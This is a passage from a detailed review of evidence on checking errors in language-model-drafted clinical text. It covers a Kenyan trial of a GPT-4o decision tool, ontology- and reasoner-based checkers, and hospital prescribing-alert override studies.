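The same group then tested whether a newer version of the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal.

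The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

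The raw percentages slightly favor care without the tool, but the odds ratio, which adjusts for the clinician and clinic each patient saw, leans toward care with it. The groups were unevenly distributed. One clinic, for instance, treated 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

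The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. It was also too small to rule out rare harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospitalizations or six deaths to the tool.

The advice seems to have been mostly sound. Experts reviewed 1,000 responses that came with a red signal and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases and partly in 573. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits also rated diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate when clinicians had the tool.

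Fewer errors on paper may therefore have little measurable effect on patients, at least within two weeks. The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show what a checker would add. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events as rare as death or hospitalization would take more than 100,000 patients. Detecting the effect of a checker that removed only the few unsafe recommendations would presumably take even more.

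### What could detect these errors

The table below sorts some of the errors that these studies describe by the least information that could reveal them. It does not give a detection rate, because nobody ran a reasoner on these drafts and researchers may choose examples that are striking. In the table, "the ontology" includes any safety and disjointness axioms that the designers have added. Several examples come from the 2024 preprint of Asgari and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, which prints the faulty sentences.

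| Least information needed | Error | Study | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ontology alone | no clear example | | |
| ontology and record | calls a patient who never smoked a former smoker | Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| ontology and record | lists rheumatology and neurology follow-up that nobody arranged | Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| ontology and record | reports acetaminophen that the patient never received | Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 |
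| ontology and record | gives an old assessment score as the current one | Nakano and Imura | undisclosed |
| source text | dates a cough to two weeks ago instead of more than three | Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| source text | reports no other significant symptoms in a patient who felt tired and hot | Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| source text | suggests stress as a cause of chest pain, which the doctor never did | Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 |
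| source text | describes a non-smoker as a pipe smoker | Draper and colleagues | undisclosed |
| clinical judgement | treats an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal at Nairobi's altitude | Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o |
| clinical judgement | focuses on sinusitis in a snoring child without considering enlarged adenoids | Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o |

#### The ontology alone

An error can be detected from the ontology alone only if it makes the draft impossible or unsafe for every patient, as when a plan combines two drugs with a dangerous interaction. Some of the 54 inappropriate medications in the Kenyan review may have been errors of this kind, but the paper doesn't list them.

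The nearest example in the preprint is a note that listed a missed dose of medication under past medical history, next to epilepsy. A hospital could require every entry in that section to be a disorder or a procedure, and the hierarchy would show that a missed dose is neither. This rule would check the form of the note, much like the HL7 rules that Heymans and colleagues tested. It would find the misplaced entry but would not show that it belonged with the patient's current complaint.

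#### The ontology and the record

The claim about the former smoker is an actual contradiction. If the patient's record has a code for never having smoked, a disjointness axiom for *never smoked* and *former smoker* would reveal the contradiction.

Checking the other cases that need the record relies less on the reasoner. The checker can find the invented appointments mostly by searching the hospital's bookings. A doctor had ordered the acetaminophen, so a checker that treated the order as proof that the patient received it would accept the false claim. The checker should instead use the record of drugs actually given. Software can find the outdated score by comparing dates, once it has recognized that both scores come from the same test.

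Williams and colleagues' complete list of errors allows a rough estimate of how many belong in this group. Excluding the 15 gaps that GPT-4 filled in, the list contains 43 inaccuracies and hallucinations. Eleven are invented follow-up with specialists, three are wrong details of follow-up, four concern treatment in the emergency department, and one is the former smoker. These 19 errors, or 44%, might conflict with or be missing from a hospital's structured data. This is an upper estimate because it assumes complete data, no mistakes in extracting or linking the claims, and specialists who work at the same hospital. Detecting most of the 19 would require a database lookup more than a proof.

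#### The source text

Most errors in consultation notes can only be found by comparing the note with the conversation. When a patient mentions a new cough, the record contains nothing about it until someone files the note, so a wrong date for the cough doesn't conflict with the record. The pipe smoker would be an exception if the record from an earlier visit listed the patient as a non-smoker.

A reasoner could still help if software also turned the transcript into coded facts. It could use the hierarchy to infer that tiredness is a symptom, and so that "no other significant symptoms" is doubtful. But "significant" is a matter of judgement, and the result would depend on correctly extracting facts from conversational speech, such as the answer "no, no, no, no, yes" that Draper and colleagues quote from one patient.

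In the chest pain example, the note wrongly presents a link between stress and the pain as the doctor's assessment. Stress can cause chest pain, so the claim is medically possible, and the transcript may mention both. To detect the error, a checker has to track who said what, which a list of facts about the patient doesn't record.

#### Clinical judgement

Some judgements could become rules once someone has made them. For example, a hospital in Nairobi could lower its oxygen saturation threshold, and ordinary software could then apply it. The hospital could also add an abbreviation such as "FGC" to a dictionary of local terms. Comparing the response with the source would not show what "FGC" means, because the source contains only the abbreviation.

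Other cases would be harder to write rules for in advance. GPT-4o broke no rule by focusing on sinusitis in the snoring child, since sinusitis was a reasonable possibility. The reviewers objected that it had not considered other explanations. Similarly, one of the harmful recommendations that a Kenyan clinician followed led to an inappropriate antibiotic prescription. Safety axioms only cover drugs that a patient must not have, so a reasoner can't use them to prove that a patient doesn't need a drug.

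### Why omissions need a separate standard

A checker that tests only the claims in a draft cannot detect omitted facts. If GPT-4 leaves out a penicillin allergy, every remaining sentence can still be true, supported by the record and consistent with the others.

A good summary leaves out most of the facts in the record, so a checker that instead searched for missing facts would raise many unnecessary flags. In Williams and colleagues' study, the median length was about 800 words for the original notes and 235 for GPT-4's summaries. The transcripts in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 110 sentences, and the doctors considered only about four of these to be wrongly omitted. If the checker flagged every missing fact, a reader would have to find those four among dozens of unnecessary flags.

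Somebody therefore has to state what the document should contain, and even doctors don't fully agree on this. Williams and colleagues' reviewers initially agreed on 91.9% of their judgements about omissions and 95.8% of those about inaccuracies. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in what clinicians prefer to include.

In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), clinicians defined 72 fields for the discharge summaries of newborns leaving intensive care, including when feeding began, how long the baby received antibiotics and whether anyone had tested for sepsis. A field counts as an omission if the record contains evidence for it but the summary leaves it out. If the record has no evidence, the software writes that the item was not documented, so a reader can tell whether the information was missing from the record itself.

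The team compared summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with those that clinicians had written for 401 admissions between October 2024 and November 2025. The model's summaries scored 0.91 for completeness and the clinicians' scored 0.67. This comparison favors the model because the researchers had repeatedly revised its prompts to reduce omissions and GPT-4o mini also scored the summaries. The method of defining omissions is more convincing than the scores. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2026) also uses a jury of language models to score clinical summaries on whether facts are present.

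A description logic could express some of these requirements as integrity constraints on the draft. One constraint might require every summary to state whether the patient has drug allergies. This would have caught a major omission in Asgari and colleagues' study, where the patient said they had no allergies but the note didn't mention allergies. The team later added an instruction to always document whether the patient has drug allergies, along with other requirements. In one series of experiments, major omissions fell from 61 to none in 25 notes as the prompts improved, although several instructions changed at once.

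Conditional requirements would make better use of the ontology. Another note left out that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day. A constraint could require notes to give the smoking status of anyone with chest pain, and the hierarchy would extend it to every more specific kind of chest pain. The Kenyan reviewers criticized a response that didn't suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. A constraint based on age, sex and symptom could cover that case.

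Such rules are harder to write for details that matter only in context. GPT-4 also omitted one patient's racing heart, which the reviewer considered a major error because the symptom pointed toward a blood clot in the lung or an infection instead of a heart problem. A general rule to report every symptom would catch this omission but would also require many details that a doctor would sensibly leave out. Draper and colleagues found that scribes often omitted worries about cancer or stress at work, which are even harder to specify in advance. Fixed lists probably suit standardized documents such as newborn discharge summaries better than notes on clinic visits, where patients can raise any problem.

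## Experiments that join language models to medical knowledge

Researchers have tried to reduce errors by connecting language models to ontologies, drug databases and medical texts. The knowledge can enter at four points, which would work differently for the dental patient with a penicillin allergy:

| Where the knowledge enters | In the dental case |
|---|---|
| training | the model learns from examples or scores that discourage amoxicillin for such patients |
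| the prompt | software looks up the allergy and adds a note that amoxicillin is a penicillin |
| generation | software makes the word "amoxicillin" less likely, or impossible, as the model writes |
| the finished draft | a separate program examines the plan and flags the amoxicillin |

Only the check on the finished draft is independent of the writing. The other designs change what the model is likely to write, but they don't catch an order for amoxicillin if it writes one anyway. Banning the word "amoxicillin" would still let the model use a brand name, and would stop it from warning the dentist to avoid the drug.

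### SNOMED CT in models from 2018 to 2023

*Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models* (Chang and Sung, 2024) reviewed 37 studies from these years. In 28 of them, researchers put SNOMED CT content into the model's inputs, mostly as extra training text. Five studies used a fusion module, which combines information from SNOMED CT with the model's own representation of a text, and five used SNOMED CT to look up terms while the model was running. A study could fall into more than one category. None of the categories covers checking finished text, and Chang and Sung found no application connected directly to a health record system.

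Most of the models, in 27 studies, were BERT or its variants, which convert text into numbers for tasks such as classification and could not have drafted a treatment plan. The most common task, in 15 studies, was matching terms to concepts. SNOMED CT's synonyms help with this, but a reasoner depends on SNOMED CT's relationships between concepts, which Chang and Sung consider underused.

One of the 37 studies, by Makhervaks, Gillis and Radinsky (2023), did use the relationships to look for contradictions. They labeled pairs of sentences from medical papers as contradictory with the help of SNOMED CT, then trained models on the pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BERT's score for detecting contradictions rose from 0.66 to 0.76. The detector is still a trained model, so it doesn't prove its classifications.

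Only 19 of the 37 studies compared results with and without SNOMED CT. The review's abstract reports gains in 17 of the 19, but its limitations section gives the figure as 14 of 18. The review also lists as gains two results in which the score was lower with SNOMED CT than without it. The largest gain, 132%, was in translation from Basque to Spanish, where the starting score was very low. SNOMED CT probably helped with many of these language tasks, but the review provides little evidence on whether it makes a clinical draft safer.

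### Training on safety scores

More recently, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) aimed directly at safety in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*. They used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and a graph of about 847,000 drugs, diseases, findings and other medical entities. The model wrote eight answers to each question. A neural network that had learned from the graph scored them, with low scores for drug interactions and for effects that would push the body outside safe limits. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely. After five rounds the team removed the scoring network, so the finished model runs without it.

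The team compared this model with other designs on 500 invented scenarios. One design added retrieved passages to the prompt. Two others used a rule engine to check each finished answer for known contraindications and breaches of fixed physiological limits. If the engine raised an alert, the model tried again, up to three times, and in one of these two designs it also received a description of the problem.

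| Design | Safe according to the scoring network | Safe according to the rule engine | Answers with impossible statements, according to physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 58.4% | 54.6% | 23.7% |
| retrieval | 78.3% | 74.2% | not rated |
| rule check and retry | 76.1% | 82.4% | 9.8% |
| rule check and retry with feedback | 79.4% | 83.7% | not rated |
| training on safety scores | 90.8% | 86.4% | 5.1% |

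The ranking depends partly on the grader. Retrieval scores higher than the simple rule check when the scoring network is the grader, but lower when the rule engine is. The model trained on the network's scores leads the simple rule check by 14.7 points with the network as grader and by only 4 points with the rule engine. Abdullah and colleagues recognize that grading their model with the network whose scores it was trained on is circular, and they added the rule engine as a second grader for that reason. This solves the problem for their own model but creates it for the two designs that use rule checks, because the same rule engine did the checking.

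The physicians' ratings avoid this circularity. The physicians rated 100 answers per design without knowing which design had produced each one. Impossible statements were less than half as common with the rule check as with ordinary fine-tuning, which is encouraging for formal checks on finished output. However, the rule-checked model also scored higher on medical exam questions (68.3% against 61.2%). A drug-safety check doesn't obviously explain that, so the two systems may have differed in some other way. The further drop from 9.8% to 5.1% could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 5.1% figure is 2.2% to 11.3%.

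Even after the retries, 17.6% of the answers from the simple rule-check design failed the engine's test. The system apparently returned them anyway. If it had withheld them, every answer it returned would have passed, but the user would have had no answer in about one case in six.

Training also fixes the model's medical knowledge at one date. When the graph changes, Abdullah and colleagues have to retrain the scoring network and then the language model. With a separate checker, a hospital could instead load each month's SNOMED CT edition. They acknowledge that their finished model has no way to catch violations that training did not cover, and propose adding a check for doubtful answers.

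### Retrieval into the prompt

Retrieval makes medical knowledge easier to update because the knowledge stays outside the model. Its success depends on finding the right material and on the model using it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine these steps separately for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams, with and without 16 retrieved passages.

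Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and the 16 passages retrieved for each question together covered 33% of the statements that a good answer needed. GPT-4o used about half of the relevant passages and Llama just over a quarter, and most of the passages that either model used were irrelevant. Factual accuracy fell by up to 6% with retrieval. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query helped considerably, raising Llama's accuracy by 12% on one set of exam questions.

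Kim and colleagues retrieved passages from papers, guidelines and textbooks, so their results don't transfer directly to an ontology. If software has the correct code for a penicillin allergy, it can look up exactly which substances SNOMED CT places under *penicillin*, with no irrelevant passages. The language model can still fail to use what the software finds.

#### The medication-safety study

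Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested retrieval on prescribing errors. They wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties, with 91 errors adapted from those that pharmacists at their Singapore hospital had reported. A panel of senior pharmacists and physicians set the correct answers. Five language models then reviewed the cases, with and without access to drug monographs and the hospital's guidelines.

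Retrieval improved four of the five models but not the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which identified 51% of the errors without retrieval and 49% with it. The team therefore used Claude without retrieval in the main experiment, in which six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the model's output.

The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52%, and pharmacists with the model found 66%. The overall difference between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with only six pharmacists. The pharmacists found fewer of the inappropriate doses with the model (43%) than without it (52%). Only 35% of the problems the model reported matched the panel's list, so it also raised many false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet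 is now old, and current models would probably do better.

Ong and colleagues tested a language model as an alternative to formal rules, so the 61% is not evidence for combining language models with formal knowledge. The model checked prescriptions that people had written, using knowledge from its training and no reasoner or ontology. The study did not compare it with rule-based prescribing software, because such software varies so much between hospitals and some pharmacists would have known it better than others. The study therefore can't show whether rules would have caught more errors.

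The cases would still be useful for testing a reasoner because they mix different kinds of error. Safety axioms can describe errors involving allergies and drug interactions, but they mostly can't describe poor choices of treatment or missing drugs.

### Steering the text as the model writes

Mehenni and Zouaq (2024), in *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, used SNOMED CT to influence the wording of a summary as it is generated. Their software keeps several possible continuations of the text and drops the lower-scoring ones. After every ten tokens (words or parts of words), MedCAT identifies the SNOMED CT concepts in each continuation. A continuation scores higher if its concepts belong under the current topic or appear in the topic's definition. For example, SNOMED CT defines fever in terms of body temperature, so when the topic is fever, a continuation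 that mentions temperature scores higher. Continuations also score higher if their wording resembles the patient's notes.

For Phi-3, a small language model, the share of extracted statements that the notes supported rose from 0.83 to 0.90. Keeping several continuations, without using SNOMED CT or the notes, raised it to 0.85. The remaining gain may come from SNOMED CT, from rewarding text that resembles the notes, or from both. In full summaries, the share of concepts that did not appear in the notes fell from 45.7% to 38.0% with Phi-3, but only from 45.4% to 43.8% with another model, Zephyr.

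No clinician assessed the results. MedCAT guided the writing and also identified the concepts for the second measure, so its mistakes could affect both. Mehenni and Zouaq also warn that the program that judged support was not trained specifically on medical text.

This method would not protect the dental patient. If the topic is drugs, mentioning amoxicillin raises the hierarchy-based part of the score because amoxicillin is a drug. The patient's allergy does not affect that part.

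Stricter methods rule out some continuations altogether. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of general-purpose systems, describes one that lets a model write only chains of facts that exist in a knowledge graph, though such a chain may still not answer the question. Removing the restriction barely changed the number of correct answers, but it made the chains behind them much less faithful to the graph.

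Another option, as in VerClin, is to finish the reasoning before any writing starts. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026) describes software that turns the output of a clinical graph reasoner into facts, conclusions and permitted recommendations, each with a record of the rule behind it. A language model would then put these into prose without adding anything. That restriction would stop the model from adding an amoxicillin order, but it is only a proposal, and nobody has evaluated whether software can enforce it.

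### Checking finished drafts with a patient graph

In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks discharge summaries one sentence at a time. It turns each patient's records into a graph, retrieves the part relevant to the sentence, and has a language model grade that evidence as explicit support, indirect support, no support or contradiction. For instance, long-term metformin treatment counts as indirect support for a claim that the patient has diabetes.

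On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the system found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the contradictions it reported were real. Its F1 score was 0.831, compared with about 0.55 for the same language model before training for the task. Adapting the graph's construction to medicine cut the average number of entities per patient from 240 to 58 and raised the F1 score by 43%.

These figures may not hold for errors that occur naturally. A language model created the test errors by changing correct sentences, for example by turning 81 mg of aspirin into 325 mg. The checker trained on errors from the same source, so it could have learned patterns specific to that source. If contradictions are rarer in real summaries than in the test set, a larger share of the flags will be false.

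*CuraView* is an independent check in that it examines the text after the model has written it. But a language model makes the final judgment, as in VeriFact, so the graph supplies evidence, not proof. Ye and colleagues did not test whether a reasoner would judge the same evidence better.

### Isolating the reasoner's contribution

None of these experiments ran a description logic reasoner on a clinical language model's output, although such tests may exist elsewhere. Some systems combine several designs, which makes it hard to tell which part helps. *MedRule-KG* (2025), for example, describes a pipeline that puts facts from a graph into the prompt, makes unsafe wording less likely during generation, and runs a rule-based verifier at the end.

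To measure what a reasoner adds, researchers could give clinicians the same drafts under four conditions:

| Condition | What the checker uses | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| no checker | nothing | how many errors clinicians catch unaided |
| second language model | the record and a written list of contraindications | how well a checker without formal logic does |
| lookup table | coded facts and a list of forbidden combinations | how far matching codes is enough |
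| reasoner | the same coded facts, with the contraindications as axioms | what inference adds |

The drafts have to stay fixed, because if a checker returns a draft to the model for revision, the result also depends on how well the model revises. A separate group of clinicians should label the errors before anyone runs a checker, so that no checker's output can influence the labels used to score it.

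All three checkers should have the same medical knowledge, or the experiment will partly compare their sources. The lookup table and the reasoner should also use the same linking software. Because that software often assigns the wrong codes, researchers could run both again with codes corrected by a person. If the reasoner then finds many more errors, linking was the main obstacle.

The result could depend on which lookup table the reasoner is compared with. A table that lists only *penicillin allergy* with *penicillin* would miss amoxicillin, which would make the reasoner look impressive by comparison. Software can extend the table to every drug that SNOMED CT's stored hierarchy places under *penicillin*, and this version would catch amoxicillin too. The experiment should include both tables. The difference between their results would show the value of the hierarchy, and only what the reasoner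 finds beyond the extended table would show the value of reasoning afresh about each patient. For instance, the reasoner could catch a conflict that the extended table misses when a clinician has composed an allergy code from several concepts, because the stored hierarchy has no entry for that code.

If the extended table did as well as the reasoner, a hospital would need to run the reasoner only once per SNOMED CT edition, to build the table.

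The study would also have to be large if it used naturally occurring errors. In the Kenyan review, 3.7% of responses recommended an inappropriate medication. At that rate, researchers would need about 5,400 responses to collect 200 such errors. Planting errors would take much less work, but a checker that catches an altered aspirin dose may miss the mistakes that models make on their own.

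## Evidence from prescribing alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software already does a simpler kind of checking. When a clinician orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and shows an alert if a rule matches. These alerts are the closest long-running precedent for using a reasoner to check a language model's drafts, because both apply fixed rules to a patient's data and leave a person to decide what to do about a flag.

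Prescribing alerts are an imperfect analogy for checking drafts, though. A prescriber picks the drug from a coded list and enters the dose and route in separate fields, so the software doesn't have to interpret prose. A checker for drafts has to extract and link the claims first, which would probably cause more false flags. The rules for prescribing alerts usually come from commercial drug databases, which often disagree, and the software looks up codes instead of deriving consequences from axioms. The alerts also cover only orders, so they can't detect an invented diagnosis in a discharge summary. The person who sees an alert has just chosen the drug and may have a good reason for it, whereas a clinician reviewing a draft may not have considered the drug at all.

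### Testing alerts with simulated orders

Since 2009, US hospitals have been able to check their alerts with a test from the Leapfrog Group, a patient safety organization. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A hospital enters invented patients into its record system, with their diagnoses, laboratory results and other details. A clinician then orders drugs for them and notes how the software responds. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that trigger a warning or a block.

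The test also includes harmless control orders, because otherwise a hospital could get a perfect score by showing an alert for every order. Leapfrog disqualifies less than 1% of participants each year, either for reporting too many alerts on the control orders or for taking longer than six hours. The score counts only the dangerous orders, so a hospital with a high score may still have many false alarms in daily use.

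The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Hospitals did best on allergies, scoring 98.4% in 2018. Throughout the period they did worst on drugs that a patient's diagnosis rules out, scoring 33.2% in 2018.

These averages don't show whether the drug databases or the hospitals' use of them caused the failures. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) investigated this for Medi-Span, a commercial database from Wolters Kluwer, in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. They ran one hospital's 2018 version of the test on Medi-Span outside any record system, with every alert switched on. They compared the result with the scores of 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span between 2017 and 2019.

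Medi-Span scored 94% as designed. The hospitals averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019. The table shows some of the categories.

| Type of check | Medi-Span as designed | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| interaction between drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
| duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| age | 100% | 22% |
| route, such as by mouth or by injection | 50% | 95.3% |
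| all checks | 94% | 65.7% |

The figures of 100% and 36.1% for diagnosis checks compare the product with hospitals' use of it, and don't show a decline over time. Hospitals did better than the product only on checks of the route by which a drug is given, possibly in part because many remove dangerous routes from the order form. For example, some let prescribers order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, so nobody can order it into the spinal fluid by mistake.

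Two of the five researchers worked for Wolters Kluwer, which sells the database and benefits from a finding that local configuration is at fault. The 94% comes from a single version of the test, and the team left out two kinds of check that they couldn't run on the product. They don't report how many unnecessary alerts Medi-Span would show with everything switched on, and avoiding those is presumably why hospitals switch some alerts off.

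Hospitals configuring the product can choose how severe an interaction must be to trigger an alert, how far a dose must exceed the recommended one, and whether an allergy alert covers only the recorded drug, its whole class, or related classes as well. With the narrowest allergy setting, a hospital would presumably get no alert about amoxicillin for the dental patient, whose record lists a penicillin allergy.

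These local choices seem to matter much more than the record system. Co and colleagues found that the record system's vendor explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. They also cite preliminary results from 2024 in which scores ranged from 26% to 89% across a group of 16 hospitals that all used the same record system and drug database.

Missing data can also prevent an alert. Most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the problem list, so alerts about drugs that harm a fetus may not appear. A reasoner would face the same obstacles, though it might help where a hospital's rule lists a diagnosis but omits some of its subtypes. But Medi-Span already had the rules to pass every diagnosis check in the test, and better inference would not have switched those rules on or supplied missing diagnoses.

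### Why clinicians override alerts

At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, the prescribing software interrupts anyone who prescribes two drugs whose interaction is classed as "very severe". To continue, the prescriber has to type a reason and enter a password. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,409 of these alerts between January 2019 and January 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them.

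About half of the alerts involved two anticoagulants. The software looked for interacting drugs up to seven days before and after each order, so it raised an alert when a doctor replaced one anticoagulant with another, even if the patient never took both at once. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found overlapping prescriptions for the two drugs in only 88 (1.1%). Across all the interactions, they recommended a change in 3.2% of the 14,320 overrides they reviewed.

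The rule against combining anticoagulants was sound, but the software applied it to drugs that weren't given at the same time. If a reasoner were told that all the orders from those two weeks were current, it would validly derive the same false alarm.

In a survey of doctors, 88.4% of the 173 respondents rated the system at least moderately useful, although only about one in ten of those invited replied. Respondents disagreed about the anticoagulant alert, which 56 named as the least useful and 53 as the most useful.

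Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a similar override rate at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. In 2020, doctors there overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts (92%). In 33.0% of the overrides they said they would monitor the patient, in 27.1% that they would adjust the dose, and in 25.7% that the patient had already tolerated the combination. An alert may have been useful if it prompted the doctor to monitor the patient, even though the software recorded an override.

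Allergy alerts are closer to the amoxicillin example. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, while 65.8% were for a different drug in the same class and 24.5% were for a drug that might cause a cross-reaction. An ontology would mainly contribute reasoning about classes to such a check, and here class matches produced most of the alerts that prescribers overrode.

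In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before. In 52%, the patient had received it after someone had recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress many of these alerts. In an ordinary description logic, adding the fact that the patient tolerated an earlier dose can't remove a flag, so other software would have to filter the flags.

But prior tolerance probably doesn't explain all the overrides. Prescribers overrode 98.7% of the alerts for exact matches and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Affected patients had an average of 11 alerts each, so prescribers may have come to override them out of habit.

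### Appropriate overrides and useful alerts

Overriding an alert can be appropriate. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They considered 338 of the overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the figure may not apply to their colleagues. The practices had also removed many unimportant alerts beforehand, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest.

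The other 158 overrides exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp drop in blood pressure. Even an appropriate override could leave a patient at risk. In 121 of the appropriate cases, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but according to the records, only 43 of these patients were monitored. Some of the promises in Medina may also have been broken.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, so an override rate alone is a poor measure of a checker's quality.

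A hospital can instead ask pharmacists to judge the alerts. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) did this for 160 patients in Erlangen, Germany, between July 2022 and July 2023. Pharmacists assessed 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. Of these, 535 (82.7%) had correct content, but only 105 of those 535 (19.6%) were relevant to the patient. For example, taking candesartan with spironolactone can raise potassium too far, but the pharmacists considered this alert irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

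Only 16% of the assessed alerts were therefore both correct and relevant, although the hospital had already switched off 12 of the software's 19 types of check. A sound reasoner can guarantee that a flag's content is correct if its input is true, but not that the flag matters for the patient, unless the designers have also written down what makes it matter, such as a high potassium level.

The software also missed many problems. Pharmacists made 244 interventions for these patients, and 158 of them (64.8%) were unrelated to any alert.

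### Evidence that patients benefit

The most encouraging evidence comes from hospitals that replaced paper orders with computerized ones. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler et al., 2014) combined the results of 16 studies. Six of these measured preventable adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by medication errors. These injuries were about half as common with computerized ordering (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Medication errors also fell by about half.

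Thirteen of the 16 studies compared a hospital before and after it installed the new software. This design attributes the whole improvement to the software, but the hospital may also have trained its staff or revised its procedures, and either could reduce harm. If the hospital acted after an unusually bad year, the number of injuries would probably have fallen anyway. The software can also change how many errors reviewers find, because electronic orders are easier to search than paper ones.

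The results also don't isolate the effect of alerts, because computerized ordering changes prescribing in many other ways. The risk ratio for medication errors was 0.44 in studies of systems with decision support and 0.51 in studies of systems without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only four studies covered systems without decision support, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. It doesn't show that adding alerts to a computerized system halves injuries.

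In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies. Of these, 58 reported better prescribing, including 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies but only 8 of the 13 randomized trials. About one study in six measured patient outcomes, and seven of those reported a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays. However, most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

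Study design can matter a lot when evaluating alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 7 of 10 earlier non-randomized trials reported better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomized trials were less favorable, and one found more deaths with alerts in non-teaching hospitals. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no association between alerts and lower mortality, though the alerts were associated with less progression of the injury. These alerts detect a condition instead of checking an order, but their results are a good reason to test a checker for drafts in a randomized trial.

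### How many flags would be right

False alarms are a particular problem when errors are rare. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 sentences, of which 1.47% are wrong, the hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found in GPT-4's consultation notes. Suppose also that it flags 80% of the wrong sentences (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the correct ones (its specificity). The 80% and 95% are assumed, not measured.

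The 1,000 sentences include 14.7 wrong ones and 985.3 correct ones. The checker flags 0.80 × 14.7, or about 12, of the wrong sentences and misses 3. It also flags 0.05 × 985.3, or about 49, of the correct ones. About one in five of its flags is therefore right (12 of 61).

The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

| Wrong sentences per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
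|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 80% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 19% |
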